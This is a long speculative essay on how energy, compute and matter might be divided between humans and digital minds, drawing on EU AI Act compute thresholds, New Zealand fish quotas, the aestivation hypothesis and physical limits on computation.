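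Raising the threshold to 10^26 would not help for long. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those counts are roughly comparable with the earlier list, a tenfold increase would give regulators about another year and a half.

Outsiders also can't always tell whether a model is above the threshold. When a developer doesn't disclose a model's compute, Epoch AI sometimes infers it from test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. It estimated that Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, was trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to class it as a systemic risk. The true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

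### Should the threshold go up or down?

Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary "to reflect the state of the art". The Commission has not yet committed to doing so. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision, along with a way for companies to rebut the presumption.

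Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model's capabilities don't present a systemic risk. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that two months later the Commission still hadn't promised a new number, although tens more models were about to cross the threshold and the rules were due to become enforceable in August.

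A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two opposite ways. Companies spend more on training each year, so ordinary models now pass a line that lawmakers drew for exceptional ones, which is a reason to raise it. Algorithms also improve, so developers can reach a given level of capability with less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, and points out that a threshold meant to catch dangerous models must therefore come down. If a single consumer chip were eventually enough to train such a model, compute thresholds would be useless.

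The two answers already give thresholds about 2,600 times apart. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6 times a year. A threshold that kept its 2023 position relative to the leading models would have risen about 97-fold in three years, to roughly 10^27 FLOP. One that kept covering models with the same capabilities would have fallen 27-fold, to about 4 × 10^23, even at the slowest estimate of algorithmic progress. Lawmakers who want a threshold to stay "the same" have to choose whether it follows the leading models or a fixed level of danger, and the phrase about the state of the art seems to fit the first choice better.

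*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) takes up the researcher Sara Hooker's criticism that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Developers can get around them by fine-tuning an existing model with less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train it originally, by training a small model to imitate a large one (distillation), or by using more compute to produce each answer.

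*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing threshold regimes puts any duty on *inference*, the compute spent on running a model after training. For a digital mind, inference is closer to daily life, while training is closer to an upbringing. A ration copied from these laws would therefore count training compute and leave out the inference compute the mind needs to keep going.

### Fish by the tonne

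New Zealand's quota system is the better guide to rations, because people there owned the physical amounts. The system covered most species from 1 October 1986, although nine deepwater companies had held quotas since 1983. Each quota gave its owner a permanent right to catch a fixed number of tonnes of one species in one area every year. Mace and Sissenwine, who worked with the country's fisheries researchers at the time, describe what followed in *ITQs in New Zealand* (1992).

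Officials set a total allowable catch for each stock. The government would buy quota back at the market price if the total had to fall, and sell more if it could rise. Officials expected to sell more quota than they bought, because good management was supposed to make the stocks grow, according to Fisheries New Zealand's *Allocation, Trade and Holding of Quota*.

The government began by buying back quota. It had awarded inshore quota based on past catches and let fishers count their best two of three seasons, so the total came to more fish than the sea could supply. At the prices fishers first asked, 60 per cent of the reductions it wanted would have cost NZ$100 million, so it set a lower price and warned that it would make any remaining cuts without compensation. It bought 15,700 tonnes for NZ$42.4 million and cut another 9,500 tonnes without paying.

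Much of that money probably bought rights to fish that nobody was going to catch. Claims to snapper came to 12,200 tonnes, against an allowed catch of 6,500, but fishers had landed only 8,600 in the season before the system started. By this measure, almost two-thirds of the cut from claims to allowed catch did not reduce actual landings. Mace and Sissenwine suspect that fishers had inflated their catch histories because they saw quotas coming. Similarly, if a government announced that it would base each digital mind's ration on past electricity use, owners would leave the machines running to get larger rations.

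The government then sold too much quota. It raised the allowed catch of hoki from 100,000 to 250,000 tonnes in a single year, partly because of one acoustic survey that was later found to have grossly overestimated the stock. Hoki accounted for NZ$53.2 million of the NZ$84.2 million the government earned from selling and leasing quota.

The mistake with orange roughy, a deepwater fish, was worse. The species proved much less productive than scientists had believed, and the allowed catch from the largest stock was three times even the most optimistic estimate of what that stock could sustain. Buying back enough roughy quota would have cost between NZ$60 million and NZ$150 million. The government had planned to pay for buybacks from a fund filled by quota sales and annual charges on quota owners. It spent the money elsewhere and never set up the fund, although one official's published account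 described the fund as if it existed.

### Who paid for the change to shares

On 1 April 1990 the New Zealand government changed the quotas in its main system from fixed tonnages to percentages of the allowed catch. Fisheries New Zealand explains that each stock now has 100 million shares, and a share's owner may catch the matching fraction of whatever total the minister allows. NZ Rock Lobster's *Quota Management System (QMS)*, an industry guide, gives the example of someone with 4 per cent of the quota, who may take 4 per cent of the catch. If the allowed catch is 1,000 tonnes, that person may take 40 tonnes. If the minister halves the total, the person may take 20 tonnes and the government owes nothing.

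The reform moved the risk of low fish stocks from the state to the fishing industry. Before that, the 1986 law required the state to compensate quota owners at market value for compulsory cuts, according to the website of option4, a recreational fishing group. The industry accepted the change in return for a five-year freeze on the annual charges and a promise that the money from those charges would compensate owners for cuts. This was poor insurance, because most of the charges came from fishing the species most likely to need large cuts, such as roughy and hoki. Deeper cuts would therefore leave less money for compensation.

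Shares did give owners a reason to pay for better research, since they now gained or lost with the stock, but also a reason to press for a higher total catch limit whenever fish seemed plentiful. The change was probably still worth making, because the old system's record was poor and a guaranteed tonnage is worth little if the fish aren't there. Mace and Sissenwine found little evidence by 1990 that stocks had improved, and the industry caught only 66 per cent of what its quotas allowed in 1988/89.

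The shares didn't help people left out of the first allocation. Boat owners received quota, while skippers, crews and fishing towns got none. A 1983 law had already removed many part-time fishers, often rural Māori, from the fishery without compensation. Māori sued under the Treaty of Waitangi, their 1840 agreement with the British Crown, and from 1987 court orders stopped the government from adding most new species to the quota system. A division between humans and digital minds would have the same weakness, because many eventual claimants wouldn't exist when the allocation was made.

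### How much more will a watt do?

Fish stocks can fall as well as rise, but the number of operations a chip does per joule has mostly gone up. Epoch AI estimates that leading AI chips become about 40 per cent more efficient each year. At that rate, hardware would be 5.4 times as efficient after five years.

Not every chip generation follows the trend. Sharma calculates that Nvidia's R200, which entered volume production in 2026, does about 2.5 × 10^13 four-bit operations per joule at its peak, fewer than the 4 × 10^13 of the older B200, because the power each chip draws has roughly doubled. Nvidia says the newer system is more efficient overall, mostly because it moves data faster. Whether a particular digital mind would benefit depends on whether data movement or arithmetic was limiting it.

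Algorithmic progress is larger and much less certain. The range of 3 to 60 times a year refers to the fall in compute needed to *train* a model to a given level, and the compute needed to run it needn't fall at the same rate. A mind with a fixed design might not be able to use new algorithms without becoming a different mind.

If better hardware and algorithms together tripled the thought a digital mind got from each joule every year, its 10 kilowatts would support 3^5 = 243 times as much thought after five years. It could use the gain to think faster, and so live more subjective time in each hour, to solve harder problems, or to run copies of itself. From the hardware trend alone, the five-year multiple would be 5.4. If the yearly gain were 60-fold, the multiple would be nearly 800 million, though this is not a forecast.

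The human's 100 watts of food would still keep one person alive in the fifth year. Heat pumps and better insulation could get more out of the rest of the 2.5 kilowatts, but not 243 times more.

### Four guarantees, five years later

A guarantee to the digital mind could fix its power, its compute, its capabilities, or its percentage of the supply. The table splits the threefold yearly gain into factors of 1.4 for hardware and about 2.1 for algorithms. The percentage rule gives the mind 80 per cent of the supply. The supply is 12.5 kilowatts in 2026, which exactly covers both members of the reference pair, and is assumed to grow by a tenth in five years. The last column shows how long an unmodified 2026 mind could run each day on 2026 chips with only the power in the second column.

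| Guarantee made in 2026 | Power needed in 2031 | Compute (FLOP/s) | Thought compared with 2026 | Running time for an old mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kilowatts | 10 kW | 5.4 × 10^16 | 243 times | 24 hours |
| 10^16 FLOP/s | 1.9 kW | 10^16 | 45 times | 4.5 hours |
| The capabilities of one 2026 mind | 41 W | 2.2 × 10^14 | the same | 6 minutes |
| 80 per cent of the power supply | 11 kW | 5.9 × 10^16 | 267 times | 24 hours, with 1 kW to spare |

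*Fixed watts* give the digital mind the whole gain from more efficient chips, provided that it can pay for them. If chips stop improving, the mind keeps the computation it already has. The supplier bears the risk of a power shortage. This rule protects older digital minds, since their old chips keep getting the power they need. But an old mind that had to earn its living would struggle even with its full ration, because a newer mind could do the same work with far less electricity.

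With *fixed FLOP/s*, the mind benefits from better algorithms, and whoever supplies the compute keeps the savings from better hardware. After five years that saving is 8.1 kilowatts, enough for three people at today's average energy use or four more such digital minds. A law would have to specify who gets it, or it would go to the data centre's owner. British regulators have dealt with a similar question since 1984, when they limited the telephone company BT's price rises to inflation minus 3 percentage points. Customers received the expected saving and BT kept anything beyond it. A compute guarantee could use the same method, but a regulator who overestimated progress, as officials overestimated the hoki stock, would leave the minds that depended on it with too little compute.

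The supplier also bears the risk that chips stop improving and has a reason to deliver the cheapest operations available. If those were four-bit operations, an old mind that needed 16-bit numbers might receive its full quota in a form it couldn't use.

*Fixed capability* lets the digital mind live the same life each year, as food does for the human. In that respect it is the most even-handed rule. The supplier keeps all the savings but bears the risk that costs don't fall. However, someone has to define the capability, a difficulty that EU lawmakers avoided by counting compute.

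Fixed capability could also be the most dangerous rule for older minds. A supplier could meet the guarantee most cheaply by distilling the old mind into a small successor with the same abilities. The successor might not be the same individual, so an old mind could reasonably refuse. If the supplier then paid only for the 41 watts the successor would need, the old mind would run for six minutes a day. A safer wording would promise to keep a *particular* mind running at its present pace on whatever hardware it needs. The supplier would then pay for old chips and spare parts.

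*A percentage of supply* works like New Zealand's shares. The holder gets more when supply grows and less when it shrinks, and the supplier promises no fixed amount. An old mind keeps its power as long as the total supply doesn't fall. A guaranteed percentage of the world's *compute* would be less useful to it, because most of that compute would be on new chips that it might not be able to run on.

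### Who can absorb a bad year?

Suppose the 12.5-kilowatt supply falls by a fifth, to 10 kilowatts. Under fixed percentages, the human gets 2 kilowatts and the digital mind gets 8. If the human instead gets a fixed 2.5 kilowatts, the digital mind gets 7.5 and runs for 18 hours a day. The fixed amount seems better, since a computer can pause and a person can't.

A fixed amount for humans also becomes easier to defend over time. If efficiency triples each year, a modernised digital mind could lose nine-tenths of its power after five years and still do 24 times as much thinking as it did in 2026. A sensible rule would therefore give humans a fixed amount and let digital minds share the remainder. Older minds that can't move to new hardware would miss these gains and would need a fixed amount of their own.

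Each claimant would receive little of the remainder if the number of claimants grew quickly. Shiller tentatively suggests there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s. One per cent of the world's present energy supply would give 200 million minds a kilowatt each, or two billion minds 100 watts each.

New Zealand avoided this kind of dilution by fixing the number of shares, so anyone who wants to start fishing a stock has to buy or lease from an existing owner. The same rule would stop digital minds from gaining shares by copying themselves, but it would also leave every human born after the allocation without a share of their own. Lawmakers would presumably make an exception for children, and digital minds could then argue that their copies count as children.

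## Waiting for a colder universe: when the same joule buys more computation later

A watt may support more thought five years from now because engineers keep improving chips. Sandberg and colleagues describe a much slower gain that would come even without better chips, because the universe is cooling and Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, falls with temperature. A civilisation that wanted to maximise computation might therefore gather its resources, go dormant for about a trillion years, and only then start to compute. They propose this as an explanation for why we see no aliens, and call it the *aestivation hypothesis*, after the summer dormancy of some animals.

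If a saved joule can power more computation later, any agreement that gives humans and digital minds equal stocks of energy to keep favours whoever can wait. A digital mind may be able to stop its processors for a very long time, while a person has to keep eating.

### What a saved joule would buy

Landauer's limit is kT ln 2 per erased bit, where T is the temperature of the place where the heat finally goes. Refrigerating the computer doesn't avoid this limit, because the refrigerator must do work to push the heat out into warmer surroundings. For a machine in space, the surroundings are the cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the hot early universe, which has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin.

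The expansion of space stretches this radiation and so cools it. The expansion is also speeding up, and in the long run distances should grow exponentially, at a rate H. The background temperature then falls from its present value T₀ as

T(t) = T₀e^(−Ht)

With the value of H that Sandberg and colleagues use, it halves about every ten billion years.

The temperature of the cosmic background radiation stops falling near 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin. An accelerating universe has a horizon beyond which light can never reach a given observer, and quantum theory predicts that this horizon emits very weak radiation at about that temperature. Sandberg and colleagues expect the background to reach this temperature in about 1.4 trillion years, though their own formula gives a figure closer to 1.0 trillion.

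| Where the heat goes | Temperature | Bits that one joule can erase |
|---|---|---|
| A room on Earth | 300 K | 3.5 × 10^20 |
| Today's background | 2.7 K | 3.8 × 10^22 |
| The background in about 270 billion years | 10^-8 K | 1.0 × 10^31 |
| The background at its coldest | 2.7 × 10^-30 K | 3.9 × 10^52 |

The last figure is 10^30 times the second. By this arithmetic, a civilisation could do more computation by turning the Earth's entire mass into energy and using it at the end than by using the whole observable universe the same way today.

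*A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) uses a figure of 0.65 × 10^-15 joules for one switching event in a modern logic gate. That is more than 200,000 times Landauer's limit at room temperature, so for now better engineering can save far more energy than a colder universe.

### Why some erasing is unavoidable

An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of the other three input pairs, so the gate has destroyed information and must use at least the energy set by Landauer's limit. A gate that keeps its inputs destroys no information, and in 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done this way. The machine stores every intermediate result, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards until its workspace is blank again. In principle, such *reversible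 computing* needs energy only to load the input and write out the answer.

Sandberg and colleagues accept this, so they have to explain why a civilisation would save energy at all. They answer that even a perfect design suffers errors, because heat flips some bits and others flip when a particle tunnels through the barrier that holds it in place. The machine can move each error into a spare memory cell, but eventually it has to blank the spare cells, and new memory needs blanking too. Blanking uses energy, so a digital mind's stock of energy would limit how many errors it could repair on reversible hardware before its memory filled with noise.

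### What waiting requires

Waiting a trillion years makes sense only at an extremely low *discount rate*, the rate at which someone values future goods less than present ones. The computation a joule can power grows at the rate H, about seven billionths of one per cent a year. Anyone who discounts by calendar time at a higher rate should compute now, and economists assessing public projects usually discount at one per cent a year or more.

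Sandberg and colleagues think advanced civilisations would be more patient. One reason to discount future benefits is the risk of not surviving to enjoy them, and a mature civilisation may have removed most dangers. They also cite the philosopher John Broome's view that people can discount commodities without discounting well-being. And software can be paused, so a mind paused for the trillion years would experience them as an instant, followed by an enormous gain.

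The last argument deals with impatience but not with danger, because theft and decay continue even when nobody is awake. A constant yearly risk of losing the stock reduces its expected value just as a discount rate does. For waiting to be worthwhile, that risk would have to stay below about 1 in 14 billion. Sandberg and colleagues cite a result that a system can have some chance of lasting indefinitely if it slowly keeps adding backup copies. Digital minds could protect themselves this way, but not their stored energy, which can't be copied.

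Waiting also requires everyone who shares the stock to leave it alone. Sandberg and colleagues treat each civilisation as a single actor that has solved its coordination problems, and they admit that this is hard to judge. Waiting is pointless if outsiders use up the universe's energy first, a problem raised in the 80,000 Hours podcast's notes on the hypothesis. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that sleeping civilisations would leave machines on guard, which might, for example, stop younger civilisations from launching self-replicating probes.

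Sleepers would lose some resources even if no one took them. *Hidden universal expansion*, a post by one of the hypothesis's proposers, concedes that sleepers ought to have machines gathering gas and keeping stars from drifting out of their galaxies. The universe's accelerating expansion will also separate galaxy clusters from one another in a little over 100 billion years, long before the sky reaches its final temperature.

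### Why the wait ends

If waiting always increased the computation a joule could do, nobody would ever use their energy. Sandberg and colleagues call this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". The temperature floor removes the paradox, because waiting after the universe reaches it brings no further gain. Sandberg and colleagues also suggest that a civilisation might start computing earlier, at about 10^-8 kelvin, because below that temperature tunnelling causes more errors than heat does.

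Computing warms the computer, so gaining the full factor of 10^30 would require computing extremely slowly. Their example is a civilisation the size of a supercluster of galaxies, 50 megaparsecs (about 160 million light years) in radius. Running on one watt, it would settle near 2.8 × 10^-11 kelvin, still 10^19 times hotter than the final sky. If it had to use up its matter before protons decayed, perhaps in 10^33 years, its waste heat would keep it at 7.6 × 10^-6 kelvin. A joule would then allow about 360,000 times as many erasures as it would at the temperature of today's sky. To approach 10^30, the civilisation would have to draw about 10^-75 watts and pause for 100 quadrillion years after each erasure.

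Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, found the same kind of limit for machines that surround a star to capture its light. The energy needed for computing depends on the temperature of the machine's own surface, and cold surfaces radiate very little heat. A panel facing empty space needs about 22 square metres to shed the reference digital mind's 10 kilowatts at 300 kelvin, and about 6,800 square kilometres at 3 kelvin.

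### The reply: one bit erases one bit

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that nobody needs to wait for a colder universe. Bennett is the physicist behind the 1973 result, and Hanson is the economist who modelled copied minds. Sandberg confirmed that their summary of the original argument was fair.

They hold that the resource a computer really spends is negentropy, and that one bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature. The price in joules depends on the temperature only when the entropy has to go into a bath of that temperature. To find where this assumption enters, they built a model with four parts:

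- a memory tape that starts blank and gradually fills with random bits
- a reservoir that can supply a great deal of work but can't take in any appreciable entropy
- an infinite heat bath, standing for the cosmic background, that cools on a fixed schedule
- a machine that uses work from the reservoir to push entropy from the tape into the bath

The reservoir resembles an ideal battery. *Temperature as Joules per Bit* (2024) gives the example of a weight in a gravitational field, where raising or lowering the weight changes its energy and hardly anything else. Such a reservoir can supply the energy for erasure but cannot absorb the disorder, so all of it must go into the bath, which takes kT ln 2 of energy per bit. In this model Sandberg and colleagues are right, and the civilisation should wait.

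Real stores of energy can usually absorb entropy as well. Suppose a civilisation has two well-insulated litres of water, one at 80°C and the other at 20°C. An engine running on the temperature difference can power the erasing machine, which puts the tape's entropy into the cooler litre. This can continue until both litres reach 50°C, when the water's entropy has risen by about 36 joules per kelvin. Dividing by k ln 2 gives 3.8 × 10^24 erased bits. This number does not depend on the temperature of the sky, so it would be the same in a trillion years.

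Using the water now barely reduces the work it can do later. The work it could do against a future sky at temperature T_f depends on U − T_f S, the free energy from the first section. Erasing a bit into the water leaves U unchanged and raises S by k ln 2, so the work available later falls by only kT_f ln 2. That is as little as erasing the bit in the far future would take, provided that the civilisation keeps the heat in the tank.

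The weak point of storing used heat is leakage. Cold hydrogen keeps its energy much better than warm water does, so storing used heat for a trillion years would be harder than storing unused fuel. Bennett and colleagues say they don't address the limits of insulation.

Large black holes are already far colder than the background, as Sandberg and colleagues mention in a footnote. The one at the centre of the Milky Way, with about 4.3 million times the Sun's mass, has a temperature of about 1.4 × 10^-14 kelvin. A joule of waste heat dropped into it would allow roughly 190 trillion times as many erasures as a joule radiated into the sky. Anyone who could reach it would therefore get about 14 of the promised thirty factors of ten without waiting.

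Bennett and colleagues add a cost that the original argument leaves out. Driving a reversible computer forward at a finite speed causes something like friction, and the entropy this produces per step is inversely proportional to the time the step takes. If errors arrive at a steady rate, a step that lasts a time *t* costs

a/t + bt

where *a* measures friction and *b* errors. The cost is lowest when t = √(a/b), so a mind that wanted to stretch its negentropy would run at that speed, neither as fast as possible nor as slowly. Running the machine cold reduces errors, but this isn't a reason to wait for a cold universe. An ideal refrigerator doesn't destroy the negentropy it uses, and its owner can recover it by letting the machine warm up again.

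### Greedy and patient strategies

The reply does leave one case in which patience pays. Suppose a civilisation has used up every temperature difference among its possessions, so that it has only a single lukewarm reservoir and a cooling sky. Each small amount of heat that leaves the reservoir at temperature T_R can do work through an ideal engine, and the fraction that becomes work is 1 − T/T_R. Adding up the work as the reservoir cools to the sky's temperature T, and dividing by kT ln 2, gives the number of bits it can erase:

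N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

Here C is the reservoir's heat capacity, the energy needed to warm it by one kelvin. The second bracket is 6.7 when the reservoir is 10 times as hot as the sky and 94 when it is 100 times as hot. For very large ratios the bracket is almost equal to T_R/T, so halving the final temperature of the sky doubles the yield, as Sandberg and colleagues claimed.

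A *patient* civilisation waits for the sky to finish cooling and runs its engine once. A *greedy* one harvests every small difference as soon as it appears. Each drop in temperature of size ΔT yields erasures in proportion to (ΔT/T)². Harvesting twice as often therefore doubles the number of rounds but quarters the yield of each, and the total falls by half. If the reservoir and the sky start at the same temperature and the sky cools a hundredfold, the totals are:

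| Number of equal stages in which the civilisation harvests | Erasures, in units of C / k ln 2 |
|---|---|
| 1 (patient) | 94 |
| 2 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.11 |

A perfectly greedy civilisation would get nothing from the cooling at all.

But Bennett and colleagues argue that waiting pays only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach, so that no heat leaks away unplanned, and has then run all of that matter down to a single temperature. The present universe, full of hot stars and cold gas, is very far from that state.

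Even then, a civilisation could put off waiting by sealing some of today's background radiation in an insulated box. The box would be another finite reservoir, and pushing entropy into the captured radiation is reversible, unlike losing entropy to the open sky. The civilisation could repeat this until it ran out of matter for boxes. The cooling sky is therefore a reason to seize matter, even inert matter with no other use, but not a reason to sleep.

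They call their model crude. Any civilisation can reach only a finite number of photons, and they say this might undermine both their reply and the argument it answers.

### Later work

Sandberg and colleagues do not appear to have published an answer, but two papers from 2026 take the reply into account. One of them, *Slysh haloes*, is about how to look for the waste heat of cold computers. It distinguishes the most computing per second from a given mass, which small hot machines achieve, and the most total computing from a given amount of energy, which cold machines achieve. A claimant short of time would therefore build a different computer with the same allowance than one short of energy.

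Gurses considers both ways of disposing of entropy, releasing it as heat and storing it in ordered matter, and finds the same limit for both. A civilisation confined within its cosmic horizon can perform at most about 5 × 10^122 irreversible operations, however long it waits, because the horizon can absorb only a limited amount of entropy.

The gain from waiting depends heavily on which temperature one uses in Landauer's limit. Vakili (2026), in *Landauer erasure and horizon information in an expanding universe*, uses the temperature of the cosmic horizon instead of that of the background radiation. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is then proportional to the expansion rate H, which will fall by only about a sixth from its present value before levelling off, so waiting would gain little. Vakili warns that the horizon temperature isn't that of a material heat bath, so the result doesn't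 mean that bits can be erased with so little energy today.

### What each unit would give a sleeper

Suppose the human and the reference digital mind each receive 10^12 joules. At 2.5 kilowatts, the human's stock lasts nearly thirteen years, and the human has to start using it at once. The digital mind's stock lasts a little over three years if it runs straight away. If the hypothesis is right, and the mind had ideal hardware and a cold enough radiator, waiting ten billion years first would double that time. If the stock were instead a number of bits of negentropy, waiting would gain the mind nothing, because one bit of negentropy erases one bit of information whenever it is used.

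Joules are also a poor measure of use because the two litres of water contain exactly as much energy after the erasures as before. Under a treaty that counted joules, the water's owner would have used nothing.

A treaty that counts in bits would still have to specify which surroundings it assumes. The two litres are worth 3.8 × 10^24 bits if they can exchange heat only with each other, but about 10^59 bits if they can release it to the sky at its final temperature, assuming, as the model does, that their heat capacity stays constant. Almost all of the larger value comes from waiting for the far future, and the reply's argument still allows that gain for anyone who keeps the heat in until then.

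The difference matters for estimating how much future computation a human uses up. The energy in a day's food, spent at the final temperature, would be enough for about 3 × 10^59 erasures. If the reference digital mind erased one bit per FLOP, that would run it for about 10^36 years, and a total utilitarian who didn't discount the future might object to every human meal. According to the reply, eating the food produces only about 3 × 10^27 bits of entropy. Nearly all the rest of the loss comes from letting the body's heat escape into the sky, which somebody could in principle prevent. So the human claim to food today looks far stronger if the reply is right.

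### A shorter wait for better chips

A digital mind has a much more ordinary reason to pause. If chips keep getting about 40 per cent more efficient each year, a mind that sleeps for five years and wakes on new hardware can make its 10^12 joules last seventeen years instead of three. This gain still holds after the reply, and when counting in negentropy, because the new chips waste less. It also outweighs any discount rate below 40 per cent.

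Waiting would make equal stocks of energy quite unequal in practice, but humans need not lose by it. A digital mind doesn't need its energy while it sleeps, so it could lend that energy to people without interest and be no worse off, as long as they returned it on time. People could replace what they borrowed with energy from sunlight. This resembles Bostrom and Shulman's suggestion that humans keep what is nearby while digital minds take distant galaxies, except that here humans would use the energy first.

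### Sunlight does not keep

Distributing resources as a flow benefits those who are awake to use them. A digital mind with a right to 10 kilowatts of solar power would forgo about 1.6 × 10^12 joules in a five-year sleep, more than its whole stock in the example above, unless somebody stored the electricity for it. A person needs roughly the same amount every day, and so loses nothing by receiving it as a flow.

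How much a civilisation loses by leaving starlight uncollected depends on its technology. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star turns only about 0.07 per cent of its mass into light over its lifetime, so a civilisation that could convert matter completely into energy would lose little by letting the stars burn. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases only 0.7 per cent of its mass, according to Gurses, so a civilisation limited to fusion would lose about a tenth of its supply. One limited to chemical fuels would lose far more energy in starlight than it could ever get by burning fuel.

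### Does a paused claimant keep its share?

Existing law treats flows, such as river water, differently from stocks, such as money in a bank. In much of the western United States, a farmer who leaves a water right unused for several years can forfeit it, because the unused water would otherwise run past neighbours who need it. When an American leaves a bank account untouched for years, the state takes charge of the money but will usually return it if the owner turns up. Similar rules seem sensible for digital minds that sleep until computation takes less energy. While a mind slept, its share of sunlight would go to whoever was awake, but its stored energy would be kept for its return.

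The second rule becomes harder to defend as the share grows. If digital minds held 99.99 per cent of resources and most of them were asleep, people would be forbidden to use the reserves around them, and machines would enforce the ban for owners who might sleep longer than humans have existed. The sleepers would also be vulnerable. They couldn't vote, negotiate or notice a theft, so they would need trustees who were awake.

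A contributor to the forum thread *In physical eschatology, is aestivation a sound strategy?* argues that a future AI may need the results of its computations early in order to control the fate of the universe. This is another reason to doubt that sleep should carry an unlimited guarantee. Sandberg and colleagues accept that if the expansion tore matter apart, which physicists call the Big Rip, sleepers would have to use all their resources before then.

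English and American courts faced a smaller version of the problem with people who tried to control their property long after death. The traditional rule against perpetuities let an owner leave open who would inherit for no more than 21 years after the death of someone alive when the gift took effect. A treaty with digital minds could similarly limit how long a mind may pause. The limit would need to be in calendar years, since a paused mind could otherwise claim that no time had passed.

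## Physical limits on computation, and the matter and land a mind needs

A treaty between humans and digital minds could divide matter or land instead of energy. Its fairness would then depend partly on how much thinking a digital mind could do with a kilogram of matter, which physics limits. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated this limit for a one-kilogram, one-litre computer, which he called the "ultimate laptop".

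### The fastest possible kilogram

To flip a bit, a computer has to move from one physical state to another that a measurement can reliably distinguish from the first. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a system's average energy above its lowest possible energy limits how quickly it can make this change.

*Spacetime foam* (2008) gives a short version of the proof. A quantum state is a mixture of energy levels, each of which oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. If level n has energy E_n and makes up a fraction p_n of the mixture, the overlap between the starting state and the state at time t is

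S(t) = Σ p_n e^(−iE_n t/ħ)

where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. A measurement can tell the two states apart with certainty only when S is zero. For any x that isn't negative, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to every level and adding up gives

Re S ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ + (2/π) Im S

S is a complex number, so when S is zero, Re S and Im S are both zero. Then 2Et/πħ must be at least 1, and the fastest possible flip takes πħ/2E seconds.

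A computer has many logic gates, and its designer can share the energy among them in any way. With N gates, each gets E/N and does at most 2E/πħN operations a second, so the total is 2E/πħ whatever N is. Lloyd's laptop uses all the energy in its mass, E = mc², which gives

2 × 8.99 × 10^16 / (π × 1.0545 × 10^-34) ≈ 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second

The amount of memory a computer can have depends on its entropy. A system with W possible states can store log₂ W bits and has an entropy of k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant. To estimate the most states a kilogram could have, Lloyd imagined turning all of it into light in a volume of one litre. The light would have a temperature of 587 million kelvin and an entropy of 2.04 × 10^8 joules per kelvin. Dividing that entropy by k ln 2 gives 2.1 × 10^31 bits, each of which could flip about 10^19 times a second.

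### Bremermann and Bekenstein

Before Lloyd, Bremermann (1962) conjectured in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* that no system, "artificial or living", can process more than 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram. He divided mc² by Planck's constant h, reasoning that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely a machine can measure energy in a given time. The quotient is closer to 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second per kilogram, a quarter of Lloyd's figure.

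Physicists later rejected that reading of the uncertainty principle, and the review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) describes Bremermann's treatment as largely disputed, but his answer was close. He used it to show that even a computer as massive as the Earth, running for the Earth's whole age, could process no more than about 10^93 bits, while chess has about 10^120 possible sequences of moves. Some problems are therefore too large for any digital mind to solve by trying every possibility, however much matter it owns.

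The energy argument is incomplete. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum computer whose state is spread over many steps of a calculation at once and moves along them. It passes through only about three fully distinguishable states however long the calculation is, so its speed relative to its energy has no limit. Jordan concluded that a speed limit requires further assumptions, such as limits on how densely a machine can pack information and how fast signals can travel. In his design, the clock alone needs slightly more quantum bits than there are steps, so a machine of fixed volume would eventually run out of room. There is probably still a limit on how fast a kilogram of matter can compute, but it depends on more assumptions than Lloyd's formula suggests.

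Jacob Bekenstein supplied a limit on information density in 1981. He considered what happens when someone lowers an object into a black hole. The object's entropy vanishes from outside, so the black hole's own entropy must grow by at least as much, or total entropy would fall. As Bekenstein, in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, explains, this implies that a system with energy E inside a sphere of radius R has an entropy, in units of k, of no more than

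2πER/ħc

Bekenstein's formula gives a limit of about 1.6 × 10^42 bits for one kilogram in a one-litre sphere. Lloyd's estimate is about 75 billion times smaller because it counts only the states that light in a litre can have. If the kilogram collapses into a black hole, with a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres, both formulas give 3.8 × 10^16 bits.

According to *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018), the Bekenstein bound has many counterexamples if E covers only the energy of the fields inside a region. In one, a sphere is divided into nested metal shells with a single photon in one of them. Adding shells gives the photon more possible locations without raising its energy. Bekenstein replied that the shells' mass is more than enough to satisfy the bound. According to *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (2023), the mathematically proven version concerns how well a measurement can tell states apart and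 doesn't fully capture his original idea.

His reply also applies to dividing matter. A claimant who counts only the chips and leaves out everything that keeps them running makes the same mistake as the critic who forgot the shells. Bremermann's figure likewise included the mass of the power supply.

### Heat, errors and delay

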